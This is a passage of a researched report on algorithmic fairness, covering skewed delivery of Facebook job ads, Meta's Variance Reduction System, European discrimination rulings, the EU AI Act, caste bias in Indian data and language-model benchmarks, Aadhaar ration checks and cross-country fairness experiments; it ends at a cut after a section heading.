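The researchers tested whether users' early reactions explained this, since men might have clicked on the bodybuilding picture and led Facebook to show it to more men. They made pictures 98% transparent, so that users saw only a white square but software could still read the image. Across all American users, the audience was about 60% men for the stereotypically masculine pictures and about 45% for the feminine ones, whether or not people could see them. Facebook's software was evidently classifying the pictures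 and predicting who would like them before anyone had reacted.

For the main experiment, the researchers advertised eleven kinds of job, each with five different pictures. The advertisements linked to real vacancies and all ran for the same 24 hours, with the same budget and target audience. Facebook reports the region of the people it reaches but not their race, so the researchers used North Carolina's voter records, which list race, to build an audience of white voters from some regions and Black voters from others.

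The audience for the lumberjack advertisements was about 90% men and 72% white. The audience for janitor jobs was over 65% women and over 75% Black, while the audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85% women and the audience for taxi jobs was 75% Black. All the advertisements faced the same competition for the same people, so competition alone cannot explain why their audiences differed so much.

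These figures describe the researchers' own advertisements. They do not show how skewed a typical advertisement is, or that the women Facebook passed over were qualified to be lumberjacks. However, a later audit by researchers at the University of Southern California found that men and women saw different job advertisements even when the jobs required the same qualifications, according to MIT Technology Review's *Facebook’s ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021).

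Facebook had argued in court that its advertisers were "wholly responsible" for where, how and when they published advertisements, but the experiments contradict this. Ali and colleagues add that restricting targeting may make Facebook's choices matter more, because when advertisers can no longer narrow their audience, the company has a larger group to select from.

### The American system for evening out delivery

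In June 2022 Meta settled a Justice Department lawsuit accusing it of discrimination in housing advertisements. According to the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, the company paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act at the time, and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System. The settlement required this only for housing, but Meta told ProPublica and others that it would also use the system for job and credit advertisements.

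The system compares each group's share of an advertisement's views with a baseline, which is the group's share of all the advertisements that eligible users saw in the previous 30 days. To measure the gap, it adds up the size of the difference for each group and halves the total. If the baseline for women is 50% but they make up only 6% of the views of a mechanic advertisement, women are 44 percentage points below their baseline and men are 44 above theirs. The gap is therefore 44%, meaning that 44% of the views would have to move from men to women to match the baseline. The system then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for particular users to narrow the gap.

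This is a form of demographic parity with a tolerance. Meta had to keep the gap between the sexes to 10% or less for 91.7% of housing advertisements with at least 1,000 views, and the gap by race to 10% or less for 81% of them. The part of the system that adjusts the bids does not receive anyone's sex or race. But *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that if the system achieves its goal, the result is the same as if it had used those traits directly.

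Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by running 36 pairs of identical advertisements, with the system on for one advertisement in each pair. They switched it on by labelling advertisements for other things, such as golf or a university, as housing advertisements. In all 18 pairs tested for race, the gap was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. The test is partly circular, because Meta does not publish its baseline and the researchers estimated it from the average audience of the advertisements run with the system. Even so, advertisements with opposite stereotypes reached much more similar audiences when the system was on.

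Researchers used an advertisement for a hair product that Facebook normally shows mostly to Black women. When they declared the advertisement to be for a job, Facebook skewed its delivery toward Black women far less.

| How they declared the hair-product advertisement | Black users as a share of the audience |
|---|---|
| No special category (system off) | 60–65% |
| Credit or job | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

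This comparison used one advertisement, repeated three times, and covered only race, so it provides little evidence about sex. But its result fits the legal position, since the settlement set targets for housing but not for jobs.

The correction also reduced the number of people the advertisements reached by about 10% across all the pairs, and advertisers paid 12% more for each person reached. In four of six tests with the hair product, fewer people in both groups saw the advertisement. Philosophers call this levelling down, meaning that a gap closes because the better-off group loses and nobody gains.

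The targets have other weaknesses. They count views rather than people, so showing a job once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as equal. They also give every advertisement the same weight, whether 1,000 or a million people see it. In a sample of political advertisements, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all views. Meta could therefore meet the 81% target for race while leaving most views uncorrected, although Imana and colleagues do not show that it did. They also tried dividing an advertiser's budget instead, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's method, so the losses came from Meta's design and were avoidable.

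In July 2025, *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) reported that Meta was still applying the system to all three kinds of advertisement. The settlement was due to expire on 27 June 2026, according to a letter that the US Department of Justice sent the court on behalf of both sides. Meta's obligation to meet the housing targets was due to end with it, and Meta never had such an obligation for job advertisements.

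### European tests and the legal standard

Global Witness, a campaign group based in Britain, ran its own tests in several European countries. It took real vacancies from the job site Indeed, gave them neutral wording and pictures, and paid Facebook to show them without choosing an audience by sex. The table gives some of its British and French results.

| Job advertised | Country | Women as a share of the people shown it |
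|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | Britain | 4% |
| Mechanic | France | 6% |
| Pilot | Britain | 25% |
| Psychologist | Britain | 77% |
| Preschool teacher | France | 93% |
| Nursery nurse | Britain | 95% |

The group chose jobs with strong stereotypes, so these figures are probably more extreme than those for an average vacancy. They also do not measure how many women would have wanted the mechanic's job. But AlgorithmWatch's *Automated discrimination* describes an experiment in which job advertisements on Facebook and Google also reached skewed audiences.

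An organisation in Europe can justify a practice that would otherwise be indirect discrimination only if it has a legitimate aim and uses means that are appropriate and necessary to achieve it. Once a complainant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the organisation has to prove that there was none. This rule matters for algorithms because an outsider can buy advertisements and count who saw them but usually cannot inspect the software.

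### The Dutch and French decisions

Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation, took the test results to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which later commissioned Weerts's report on algorithms. The Institute ruled on 18 February 2025 that Meta's Irish company had indirectly discriminated by sex in how it showed job advertisements to Dutch users.

According to a summary by Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the complainants, the Institute held that showing job advertisements is a service under Dutch equal treatment law, so Meta must not discriminate in providing it. Global Witness's tests were enough to create a presumption of discrimination, which Meta did not rebut. The Institute also held that an advertising algorithm can reinforce stereotypes if nobody monitors it, so Meta had a duty of care to investigate how far this was happening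 and to counteract it. Meta had not shown that it had done so.

Meta had acknowledged that data on sex could be part of its algorithm, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. The algorithm learns from users' clicks, so past habits can shape what it shows next. Meta also argued that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. The complainants won only in part, because the Institute did not find the age discrimination they had also alleged.

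The Institute had already decided a case about a biased algorithm in 2023, as *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* describes (De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025). Breeze, a Dutch dating app, suspected its own algorithm of discriminating against dark-skinned users and raised the problem itself, whereas outsiders had to establish the problem at Facebook. The Institute agreed that the suspicion was justified and decided that Breeze had to prevent the discrimination.

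France's Défenseur des droits, an independent public body that handles discrimination complaints, reached a similar conclusion about Meta on 10 October 2025. According to HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*, the Défenseur found that the system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender" and that this was indirect discrimination. It recommended that Meta make its job advertising non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to respond with measures.

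The French wording sounds closer to direct discrimination, which European law rarely allows an organisation to justify. Calling the discrimination indirect makes sense if the practice is showing each advertisement to the people most likely to respond, because that rule is the same for everyone. But since Meta conceded that sex may be one of the facts used to predict who will respond, a future complainant could argue that some of the discrimination is direct.

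The Dutch Institute's opinion and the Défenseur des droits' recommendations are not binding, and neither body is a court or can fine Meta. A job seeker who wanted compensation would have to sue, but could use the findings as evidence. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at Bureau Clara Wichmann, told Anadolu Ajansı that the Dutch case was the first in Europe to hold a big technology company to account under a national equal treatment law. Meta rejected the French decision on 4 November (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025).

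European bodies applied an effects-based rule to an algorithm in the same year that US federal policy turned against such rules. In the Dutch case, the lack of monitoring counted against Meta, whereas under the American intent standard a company may be legally safer if it never tests its software and so doesn't know about a gap.

### Whether Meta only reaches the people most interested

Meta told the French regulator that its algorithms try to reach the people most interested in what is being advertised. It compared this to a sports brand advertising in a sports magazine rather than a gardening one (Napolitano, 2026, *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*). Meta also said publicly, "We do not allow advertisers to target these ads based on gender." That is true, but the bias Global Witness measured arises after targeting.

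The magazine comparison has some merit. A small garage with €100 to spend on advertising wants applications, and views by people with no interest in repairing cars are wasted. If fewer women than men want the job, requiring the advertisement to reach equal numbers of both could leave the garage with fewer applicants. The higher costs that Imana and colleagues measured show that this concern is real. Women who don't see the advertisement on Facebook can also find the vacancy on Indeed.

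Ali and colleagues had already identified several differences between Facebook and traditional media. A woman can see the advertisements in a sports magazine by buying a copy, but she cannot easily find out which advertisements Facebook is not showing her. An employer can buy space in a newspaper with a broad readership, but on Facebook the advertisement may go to an audience of men even if the employer asks for it to be shown to everyone. Journalists can also read a magazine's advertisements, but outsiders cannot normally see who received an advertisement on Facebook.

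Clicks are also a doubtful measure of interest. A woman cannot click on an ad for a mechanic's job that Facebook never shows her, so her record partly reflects which ads the software showed her. If the software predicts her interests from those of other women, she may miss a job she would have liked because they ignored similar ones. Ebadolahi suggests asking users which economic opportunities they want to see instead of guessing what is relevant to them. This would serve Meta's stated aim better than inferring users' ambitions from their sex.

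Meta's defence is therefore much stronger for sports shoes than for jobs. Ali and colleagues make the same distinction, and do not claim that a skewed audience for cosmetics is necessarily wrong. Someone who misses a vacancy may lose a career, which is a far greater loss than missing an advertisement for shoes. A fair system would also have to avoid making job advertising so expensive for employers that fewer people of either sex see it.

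### The AI Act and the choice of a fairness measure

Equality law is usually enforced after someone complains. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to look for bias in advance. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those intended to place targeted job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. Meta might argue that a general advertising system is not intended for recruitment, but its special category for job advertisements would weaken that argument.

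Article 10 of the Act requires providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name, to examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. They must then take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must also be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the system will affect. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit.

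Technical standards will supply much of the detail. Napolitano describes prEN 18283, a draft standard on bias that was open for public comment in October 2026. Its drafters accept that the measures of fairness conflict and leave the choice to the provider. Under the draft, a provider would have to:

1. identify the groups at risk, starting with the characteristics listed in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights;
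2. choose a measure of fairness for each risk and justify the choice;
3. decide how large an error is tolerable before running the tests;
4. record all this in a "bias profile" in the system's technical documentation.

Whether Facebook's job advertisements count as fair could depend on the measure used. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women could be shown an advertisement for a mechanic's job, and 100 of the men and 20 of the women would want the job. Facebook shows it to 400 men and 80 women, including 80 of the interested men and 16 of the interested women. The campaign fails demographic parity because it reaches 40% of men and 8% of women. But it satisfies equal opportunity, since it reaches 80% of the interested people of each sex. Meta could justify using equal opportunity with the argument it made to the French regulator.

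Providers would have to test their data and the system's output, but would only be advised to test real-world outcomes. The required tests could therefore miss unequal delivery of advertisements. A model might predict clicks equally well for men and women, but an advertisement could still reach mostly men because ad space shown to women costs more at auction.

Napolitano mainly objects that the people affected cannot see these choices. They have some rights to an explanation of automated decisions, but no right to know in advance which measure a provider chose, why, or how much bias it considers acceptable. The bias profile goes to the authorities but not to the public. Most providers of high-risk systems also assess their own compliance, without an external audit. Someone who is refused credit by a bank can at least challenge the refusal, as happened in a case about the German credit agency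 SCHUFA that reached the EU's Court of Justice, but the women who did not see the mechanic's job advertisement had no refusal to challenge. The skew became known only because Global Witness paid for test advertisements.

There is also a good case for letting providers choose. The worst mistake in a welfare check is to investigate an honest claimant, but in a care-management programme it is to overlook a sick patient. A single measure written into law would suit one of these systems and harm people in the other. The provider usually knows best what its system does and which errors it can reduce. Fixing the tolerances in advance makes it harder for a provider to run every test and report only the one its system passed. A written justification also gives the authorities something to question.

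But a provider knows its own product and can often guess which measure will favour it. Publishing the bias profile would let job seekers, employers and researchers challenge the provider's choice of measure, and would still allow different measures for different systems. Companies may object that publication would expose commercial secrets, but the name of a measure, the reason for choosing it and the size of the tolerated gap would reveal little about how the software works.

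## India, caste, quotas and access to digital services

The draft European standard on bias directs providers to start with the characteristics listed in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter does not name caste, although its references to "birth" and "social origin" could cover it. Every such list reflects the history of the place where it was written. Much early research on fairness in AI dealt with American courts, lenders and employers, so its tests mostly compare people by race and sex. Those tests can miss the divisions that matter most in India, such as caste.

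In *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues at Google Research (2021) examined what happens when developers apply the usual methods in India. They noted that only one of 138 papers from the 2019 and 2020 meetings of FAccT, the field's leading conference, dealt substantially with a non-Western setting.

### Caste and its proxies

Caste is a system of ranked groups into which people are born. Naik, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Sima AIunty*, describe the classical order: Brahmins (priests and teachers), Kshatriyas (rulers and warriors), Vaishyas (traders) and Shudras (labourers), each divided into many smaller castes. Dalits, whom others long called "untouchable", and Adivasis, India's indigenous peoples, rank outside and below all four. Most people marry within their caste. In a 2012 survey, only about 5% of marriages were between people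 of different castes. Indian law forbids untouchability, but caste still affects schooling, work and safety.

Sambasivan and colleagues report that Dalits make up about 17% of India's population and Adivasis 8%. Another 40% belong to the Other Backward Classes, an official category for other disadvantaged castes.

Even if a developer leaves caste out of a model, proxies can still reveal it. Surnames often do, and so can occupations such as manual scavenging, the removal of human waste by hand, which India has outlawed but which persists. Language is another clue, since only about 10% of Indians understand English. Postcodes are a weaker proxy in India than in segregated American cities, because Indian postcodes often contain both slums and expensive houses. What a proxy indicates can also vary within India. One computer scientist told the researchers that a motorbike is a nuisance in Mumbai,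 but in a village its owner is "the richest in town".

A hypothetical lender's model could pass the usual fairness tests and still discriminate by caste. All 200 of the lender's applicants are Indian, so an American form would record them as one race.

| Loans approved | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Dalit applicants | 8 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Other applicants | 42 of 60 | 42 of 60 |
| Everyone | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

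The model approves men and women at the same rate, and there are no racial groups to compare. But it approves 20% of Dalits and 70% of everyone else, a ratio of 0.29, far below the 0.8 threshold in the American four-fifths guideline.

To find this gap, the lender would need to know its applicants' castes. American researchers can estimate race from census data on surnames, but Sambasivan and colleagues found no comparable large dataset of Indian names. India's next census will record caste, but in an open-ended format. In *Open-ended caste census could be chaotic; AI cannot fix errors*, Nair (2026) reports a warning from a member of a panel on the Other Backward Classes that the answers could be unusable because officials have no legal authority to merge entries afterwards. Different spellings of one caste could therefore be counted as separate castes.

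### What 36 specialists reported

Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed 36 people, each with 10 to 30 years of work on social justice or with marginalised communities. Eleven were computer scientists, nine were activists, six worked in law or public policy, and the rest came from the social sciences and journalism. Twenty-four of the 36 lived in India. The researchers also studied news reports, policy documents and AI systems already in use, and grouped what they learned under three findings.

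The study found that Indian data often misrepresent the people they are supposed to describe. About half the population had no internet access at the time, mainly women, rural people and Adivasis. Even people who do appear in the data may be recorded incorrectly. Many apps treat each phone number as one person, but women often borrow phones. In household surveys, the surveyor may record a husband's answers as his wife's.

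Some popular lending apps took daily calls to parents, having more than 58 contacts and playing car-racing games as signs of good credit. A woman who shares her brother's phone leaves no such record. One interviewee had studied women who borrowed in male relatives' names to get around the apps' apparent bias, and then repaid the loans. The lender's data would credit those repayments to men. Reweighting by sex, as Amsterdam did by nationality, would then start from a false record of who repays.

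The interviewees also described double standards. They thought companies and the state used Indians as "petri dishes" for intrusive or poorly made products and gave them little chance to complain. In Panchkula and Nagpur, employers made sanitation workers, many of them Dalits, wear trackers with cameras, microphones and GPS. Some women avoided going to the toilet in case the camera recorded them. Making the trackers equally accurate across castes would not address the workers' objection to wearing them at all.

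The interviewees also thought Indian officials adopted AI too readily. In a 2019 international survey, Indians were the most likely to call AI exciting and mostly good for society. Delhi's police used face recognition software that reportedly could not reliably tell boys from girls. After it helped them arrest more than 1,000 protesters, an official defended it by saying, "It does not see faith. It does not see clothes." The official was repeating the old argument that leaving out a trait makes a system fair. But if police search for faces in a database of past arrests, they will find Dalits and Adivasis disproportionately often, whichever traits the software leaves out. These groups made up 34% of prisoners awaiting trial in 2015, against 25% of the population.

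These interviews are good evidence of how unfairness arises but weak evidence of how often it does, because the researchers spoke to specialists, in English, rather than to a sample of the people affected. The five researchers acknowledge that they all come from privileged class or caste positions. Some of their facts are also out of date. By December 2025, ChatGPT had 73 million daily users in India, its largest market, though that is only about one in twenty Indians.

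### Caste bias in language models

Seth, Choudhary and colleagues point out in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* that tests of language models have focused on identities such as race and gender. Several newer studies test for caste, and their findings differ.

*ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) tested models with short stories about "Person A" and "Person B" that hinted at a group without naming it, for example by having one of them wear a *janeu*, a sacred thread associated with Brahmins. The models then had to answer questions such as who had behaved badly. The stories gave no way to know, so the right answer was "unknown". The bias score amounts to the share of answers that fit a stereotype minus the share that contradict it.

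Eight models that anyone can download had an average bias score of 0.60 for caste, the worst of the six traits tested. A model would get that score if, out of 100 answers, 70 fitted the stereotype, 10 went against it and 20 were "unknown". When the researchers added fairness instructions and five worked examples to the prompt, the average fell to 0.01 for gender but only to 0.23 for caste. A developer who tested these changes on gender alone would have concluded that they worked.

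Two commercial models did better on caste even without the remedy. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.23 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.15, but the researchers tested them on far fewer questions. The caste hints are also less well validated than the others, because only ten people in India checked them.

For *RupeeBias*, Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026) wrote 39,150 prompts in which Indian technology workers asked what salary or raise to expect, what counter-offer to make or what to charge a client. They kept the worker's record the same and changed one detail, such as caste or disability. The gap between two answers is their difference divided by their average, so answers of 1 million and 1.2 million rupees have a gap of 18%. The table gives the caste results for five of the nine models. Hinglish is a mixture of Hindi and English.

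| Model | Average gap between castes, English | Average gap between castes, Hinglish | Consistency of the ranking, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8% | 8% | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12% | 11% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19% | 19% | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 27% | 39% | 0.10 |
| Sarvam 105B | 38% | 36% | 0.09 |

The last column shows how consistently a model ranked the castes across prompts, from 1 if the order was always the same down towards 0 as it varied more. Sarvam 105B, an Indian model, had the largest gaps but no statistically reliable order. A Dalit engineer who asked it about pay might get a figure far too low one day and far too high the next, which is bad advice but not a consistent penalty for being Dalit. Claude Opus 4.7 had smaller gaps but a more stable ranking, which could do more harm to one group over many conversations.

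The gaps also show only how far apart two castes' answers were, not which caste fared worse. In most of these models, the gaps between castes were about as large as those between genders. The benchmark is probably measuring, in part, a general sensitivity to any change in the prompt. It therefore does not confirm ImplicitBBQ's finding that caste is the worst case, though the two tests use different tasks.

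Nair and colleagues also tried adding "Please ensure your response is fair and unbiased" to the instructions for salary estimates. In English, this narrowed the average gap across all traits for seven of the nine models. The gap fell from 47% to 35% for Sarvam 105B but grew for GLM 5.1.

Naik and colleagues had five families of models rate matrimonial profiles from Shaadi.com, changing only the candidate's caste and income. The models judged each match from the point of view of a bride or groom of a stated caste. They rated matches within a caste up to about 30% higher than matches across castes. Ratings fell as the distance between castes grew, and Dalits received an extra penalty.

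The questions behind these ratings covered social acceptance and marital stability. Families in India often reject marriages across caste, and sometimes punish them violently, so a model that predicted this would be accurate. But a matchmaking service that used the prediction to decide whom a person sees would steer people towards their own caste and help to keep the prediction true, much as the American score that predicted cost repeated past inequality in care.

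*Invisible Filters* (2025) tested whether the caste suggested by a candidate's name affected the scores that language models gave to transcripts of Indian job interviews. Across 400 data points, it found no statistically significant effect on any of the four qualities scored, which included hireability. A sample of that size could miss a small effect. The result may also differ from ImplicitBBQ's because a full interview gives a model plenty of relevant evidence, whereas ImplicitBBQ's stories deliberately give it none, leaving only the stereotype to go on. Caste bias may therefore matter less when a model has detailed information about a person.

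Some complaints concern how a model describes people rather than a numerical gap. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026) reports a small audit of Grok, Gemini and Claude without giving a sample size. When the prompt introduced a researcher as "Rohan Kamble, a Dalit researcher", Gemini's more professional version dropped the word "Dalit". Many Dalits choose the word as a political identity, so a model that removes it to sound neutral also removes that identity. Asked about successful entrepreneurs, Gemini gave Sunita Kamble a sustainable packaging company that helped marginalised women, and gave Meena Sharma, whose surname suggests a higher caste, a health-technology company backed by venture capital. A test for negative descriptions would miss this difference because both women are described as successful.

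*Beyond Categories of Caste* (2026), a study of image generators, argues that researchers treat lower castes as the thing to fix and ignore the role of elite castes. It asks why a Brahmin cannot appear as a toilet cleaner. If an audit checks only whether Dalits appear as engineers, a model can pass without ever showing a Brahmin as a cleaner.

In November 2025 OpenAI released IndQA, a set of 2,278 questions on Indian languages and culture. A model that answers them well may still treat Indians unequally. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate criticizes companies for handling caste bias with filters after release instead of addressing it in design and training. It adds that India has no binding requirement to audit AI for caste bias.

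### Reserved places

Nearly all the specialists Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed mentioned quotas, known in India as reservations, as a possible method of algorithmic fairness. The Indian constitution provides for reservations in legislatures, public education and government jobs. They began as a remedy for the exclusion of Dalits and Adivasis, and governments later extended them to other groups, including the Other Backward Classes, women and disabled people.

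Software that allocates college places has to apply these quotas exactly. Suppose a college has 100 places and reserves 15 for the Scheduled Castes, the legal category that covers most Dalits. The software fills the 85 open places by exam marks, and three go to Dalit applicants. It then gives the 15 reserved places to the Dalit applicants with the next-best marks, so 18 Dalits get in. If a programmer treated 15 as a minimum for the whole class, the software would add only 12 Dalits to the first three, for a total of 15. Indian courts have generally required the first method for caste quotas. Both versions would pass a test that checked only whether at least 15% of the class was Dalit.

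In the United States, a public university that reserved places by race would be breaking the law, especially since the Supreme Court ruled against racial preferences in admissions in 2023. In India, software could break the law by ignoring caste. American institutions have also used quotas, as Sambasivan and colleagues point out, sometimes to exclude people, as when universities limited the number of Jewish students.

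In *Indra Sawhney v. Union of India* (1992), India's Supreme Court held that reservations should not normally exceed half of the available posts, and that better-off members of the Other Backward Classes, the "creamy layer", should not benefit. Tamil Nadu nevertheless reserves 69%, and in 2022 the court upheld, by three votes to two, an extra 10% for poorer people outside the groups already covered. In 2024 it allowed states to divide the Scheduled Castes into smaller groups so that the most disadvantaged among them could have their own share.

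Some of these limits respond to the common criticism that a group's more prosperous families take most of its reserved places. Other critics object to the quotas themselves. If the last open place goes to someone with 80 marks and the last reserved place to someone with 68, an upper-caste applicant with 75 is rejected while people with lower marks get in, though she did nothing to cause their disadvantage. Critics also say that official caste categories keep caste alive. Supporters answer that marks partly reflect the schooling and contacts a family could provide, and Sambasivan and colleagues cite several studies in which reservations shifted resources to oppressed groups. The Hindustan Times opinion article *Caste bias has made empathy impossible* (2026) argues that the rise of some marginalised castes has only hardened upper-caste resentment.

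### Fingerprints at the ration shop

Many poor households in India depend on subsidised grain from ration shops. Officials had good reason to worry about theft, because shopkeepers could sell this grain on the open market and record it as sold to real or invented households. One answer was Aadhaar, an identity number that the government links to a person's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. In shops that use Aadhaar, a household member puts a finger on a machine, which checks the print against a central database before the sale goes ahead.

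The check can exclude people who are entitled to the grain. The machine needs a connection, which rural shops may lack. Manual work and old age wear down fingerprints, some disabled people have no usable prints, and a frail person who lives alone may be unable to reach the shop. Other people's numbers have never been linked to their ration cards.

The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar measured the effect of the fingerprint requirement in a randomised experiment in the state of Jharkhand, covering areas with about 15 million beneficiaries. The requirement by itself did not reduce theft. It made collecting grain slightly more costly for the average household, and it cut benefits by about 10% for those who had not previously linked an Aadhaar number. The state later used the machines' sales records to work out how much grain each shop should still have, and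 sent it that much less. Theft then fell sharply, but households also received significantly less food.

An average can hide who bears such a loss. If 200 of 1,000 households have no linked number and each loses a tenth of its grain, the average loss across all 1,000 is only 2%. Failed scans can also be concentrated. If one scan in five failed at random, a person who tried on three separate days would have less than a 1% chance of being turned away every time. But worn fingerprints are still worn the next day, so the same people may be turned away repeatedly, as with the ten employers who share a model.

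In 2018 India's Supreme Court upheld the use of Aadhaar for welfare by four votes to one. The majority relied in part on the government's assurance that nobody entitled to a benefit would lose it because a scan had failed. Keeping that promise requires someone in the shop with the authority to accept another proof of identity. Sambasivan and colleagues heard that automation often removed such people, the local officials poor families used to go to with their problems. One interviewee said that when a central server stops a payment, "communities don't even know what has gone wrong".

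### How Indian the standard is

Sambasivan and colleagues argue that treating fairness as the main moral test for AI reflects Western thought, and they contrast it with traditions such as the anti-caste politics of B. R. Ambedkar, the Dalit leader who chaired the committee that drafted India's constitution. Their interviews support a narrower conclusion, that the difference lies mainly in the facts a fairness test has to take into account, such as who owns the phone and what a surname reveals. Most of the grievances, about surveillance, missing data and wrongful exclusion, appeal to principles that people outside India would recognise. So does the complaint of a blind passenger described in one interview, who wanted to pay electronically but had no way to report the driver who insisted on cash and drove off.

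Indian critics often make that appeal openly. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate cites the view of UN human rights bodies that caste discrimination is structurally comparable to racism. Naik and colleagues are more cautious about the comparison because caste also works through marriage and a hierarchy of many ranks, so a remedy designed for race may not work for caste.

Reservations are the clearest case of a different standard of fairness, since Indian law permits quotas that American law forbids. But Indians also disagree among themselves about them. An upper-caste applicant in Delhi who wants colleges to consider only marks would find many allies among American opponents of racial preferences, but few among the Dalit students admitted through the quota.

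## Experiments on what people in different countries call fair

Indians disagree about reservations, so no single opinion can represent the Indian view of fairness. Researchers testing NIST's statement that perceptions of fairness differ among cultures therefore have to measure differences within countries as well as between national averages. Economists and psychologists have measured both, usually by giving people in many places the same decision to make.

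### Six dollars and two workers

The largest such experiment is *Fairness Across the World*, by the economists Ingvild Almås, Alexander Cappelen, Erik Sørensen and Bertil Tungodden. The polling company Gallup ran it in 2018 with representative samples in 60 countries, about 65,800 people in all. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2020) presented the design and early results, and the finished study appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in September 2026.

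Two workers, hired online, had done the same job. One was due to receive $6 and the other nothing, with the amounts adjusted to local purchasing power. Each respondent decided, as a bystander with nothing to gain, whether to leave the payment alone, change it to $4.50 and $1.50, or split it equally. The decision was real, because it applied to an actual pair of workers. Respondents saw one of three versions, chosen at random:

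- **Luck:** a lottery had decided who got the $6.
- **Merit:** the $6 had gone to the more productive worker.
- **Cost:** a lottery had decided, but half of any money the respondent moved would disappear, so an equal split left each worker with $2.

The researchers scored each choice with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). Leaving the payment alone scores 1, the partial transfer 0.5 and the equal split 0. The average score was 0.26 higher in the merit version than in the luck version, the same increase as if 26 in every 100 people had switched from an equal split to leaving the winner with everything. In the cost version it was 0.05 higher than in the luck version. The source of the inequality therefore affected people's choices about five times as much as the cost of removing it.

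That pattern holds for the world as a whole, but countries differed widely. The table ranks ten of the 60 countries by how much inequality their people accepted in the early results, where 1 means the least accepted.

| Country | Rank when luck decided | Rank when merit decided |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 9 |
| Canada | 2 | 42 |
| Jordan | 4 | 19 |
| Egypt | 5 | 23 |
| United States | 28 | 57 |
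| Germany | 37 | 29 |
| Bangladesh | 40 | 1 |
| Spain | 46 | 43 |
| India | 58 | 36 |
| China | 60 | 58 |

Canadians shared out lottery winnings but let the better worker keep much more. Bangladeshis redistributed less of the lottery winnings than most, yet took more from the better worker than people in any other country. Countries close together in the ranking may not differ, but the ranking doesn't divide neatly into Western and non-Western countries. Jordan and Egypt were near Norway on luck, while Spain ranked below Bangladesh.

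The economists sort people into three types. Egalitarians split the money equally in both cases, libertarians accept the inequality in both, and meritocrats accept it only when the winner earned it. Each person answered only one version, so the researchers estimated the share of each type by comparing groups. Suppose 30% of a country's respondents give the winner more when luck decided and 80% do so when merit decided. Then about 30% are libertarians, 20% are egalitarians, and 50% are meritocrats.

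Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) report that the meritocratic view is most common in the Western world, and that countries disagree mainly about whether inequality caused by luck is fair. Most people in China and India opposed redistributing gains from luck, according to *Luck or merit?*, an AlphaGalileo press notice about the published study. In *Attitudes to inequality* (2022), Almås, Cappelen and colleagues write that richer people are more meritocratic than their poorer compatriots, and that richer countries are more meritocratic than poorer ones.

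This is strong evidence that average views differ, because everyone faced the same choice and knew why the payment was unequal. The meaning of the differences is less clear, because someone who leaves the payment alone may think it is fair or may think a stranger should not interfere, and the experiment counts both as acceptance. Tungodden himself told Science Norway, in *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*, that people in some cultures do not believe in luck and think everything that happens has a meaning. The study also can't show whether people accept inequality because they grew up with it, or whether their acceptance is the reason it persists.

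The small sum is less of a worry because Hufe and Weishaar (2025), in *Just Cheap Talk?*, found that high stakes did not significantly change the fairness views people expressed. They also found that most people took positions between strict egalitarianism and strict libertarianism, so the three types are simplifications.

### Disagreement within countries

A survey about pay gives a different impression of how much countries differ. In 2019 the International Social Survey Programme asked people what the chairman of a large national company and an unskilled factory worker should each earn. Bechert and Osberg (2026), in *Great Plains, Few Peaks*, divided the chairman's figure by the worker's for 51,582 respondents in 34 countries. Averaged across countries, the median respondent thought the chairman should earn about five times as much as the worker. In 2024 the typical head of a listed American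 company earned about 372 times as much as a typical production worker.

Bechert and Osberg found that differences between national averages accounted for 4.9% of the variation in these answers, and differences among people in the same country accounted for the rest. Most of the variation within countries came from the fifth of respondents in each country who favoured the largest gaps. They conclude that large majorities almost everywhere hold similar, fairly egalitarian views about top pay, and that national averages differ mainly because of an inegalitarian minority.

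The 4.9% figure makes countries look more alike than they are, because the calculation gives extreme answers great weight. Suppose nine in ten people in one country think a ratio of 4 is fair, nine in ten in another think 8 is fair, and the remaining tenth in each country says 100. A typical person in the second country considers a ratio twice as large fair, yet differences between the countries account for less than 1% of the variation.

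Even without extreme answers, countries can differ in important ways when only a small share of the variation is between them. If 25% of people in one country and 55% in another would let a lottery winner keep everything, over 90% of the variation is still within the countries. But a referendum on letting winners keep everything would fail in the first country and pass in the second. Nationality is therefore a poor guide to what any one person thinks, even where it predicts what the majority will decide.

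### Children in seven societies

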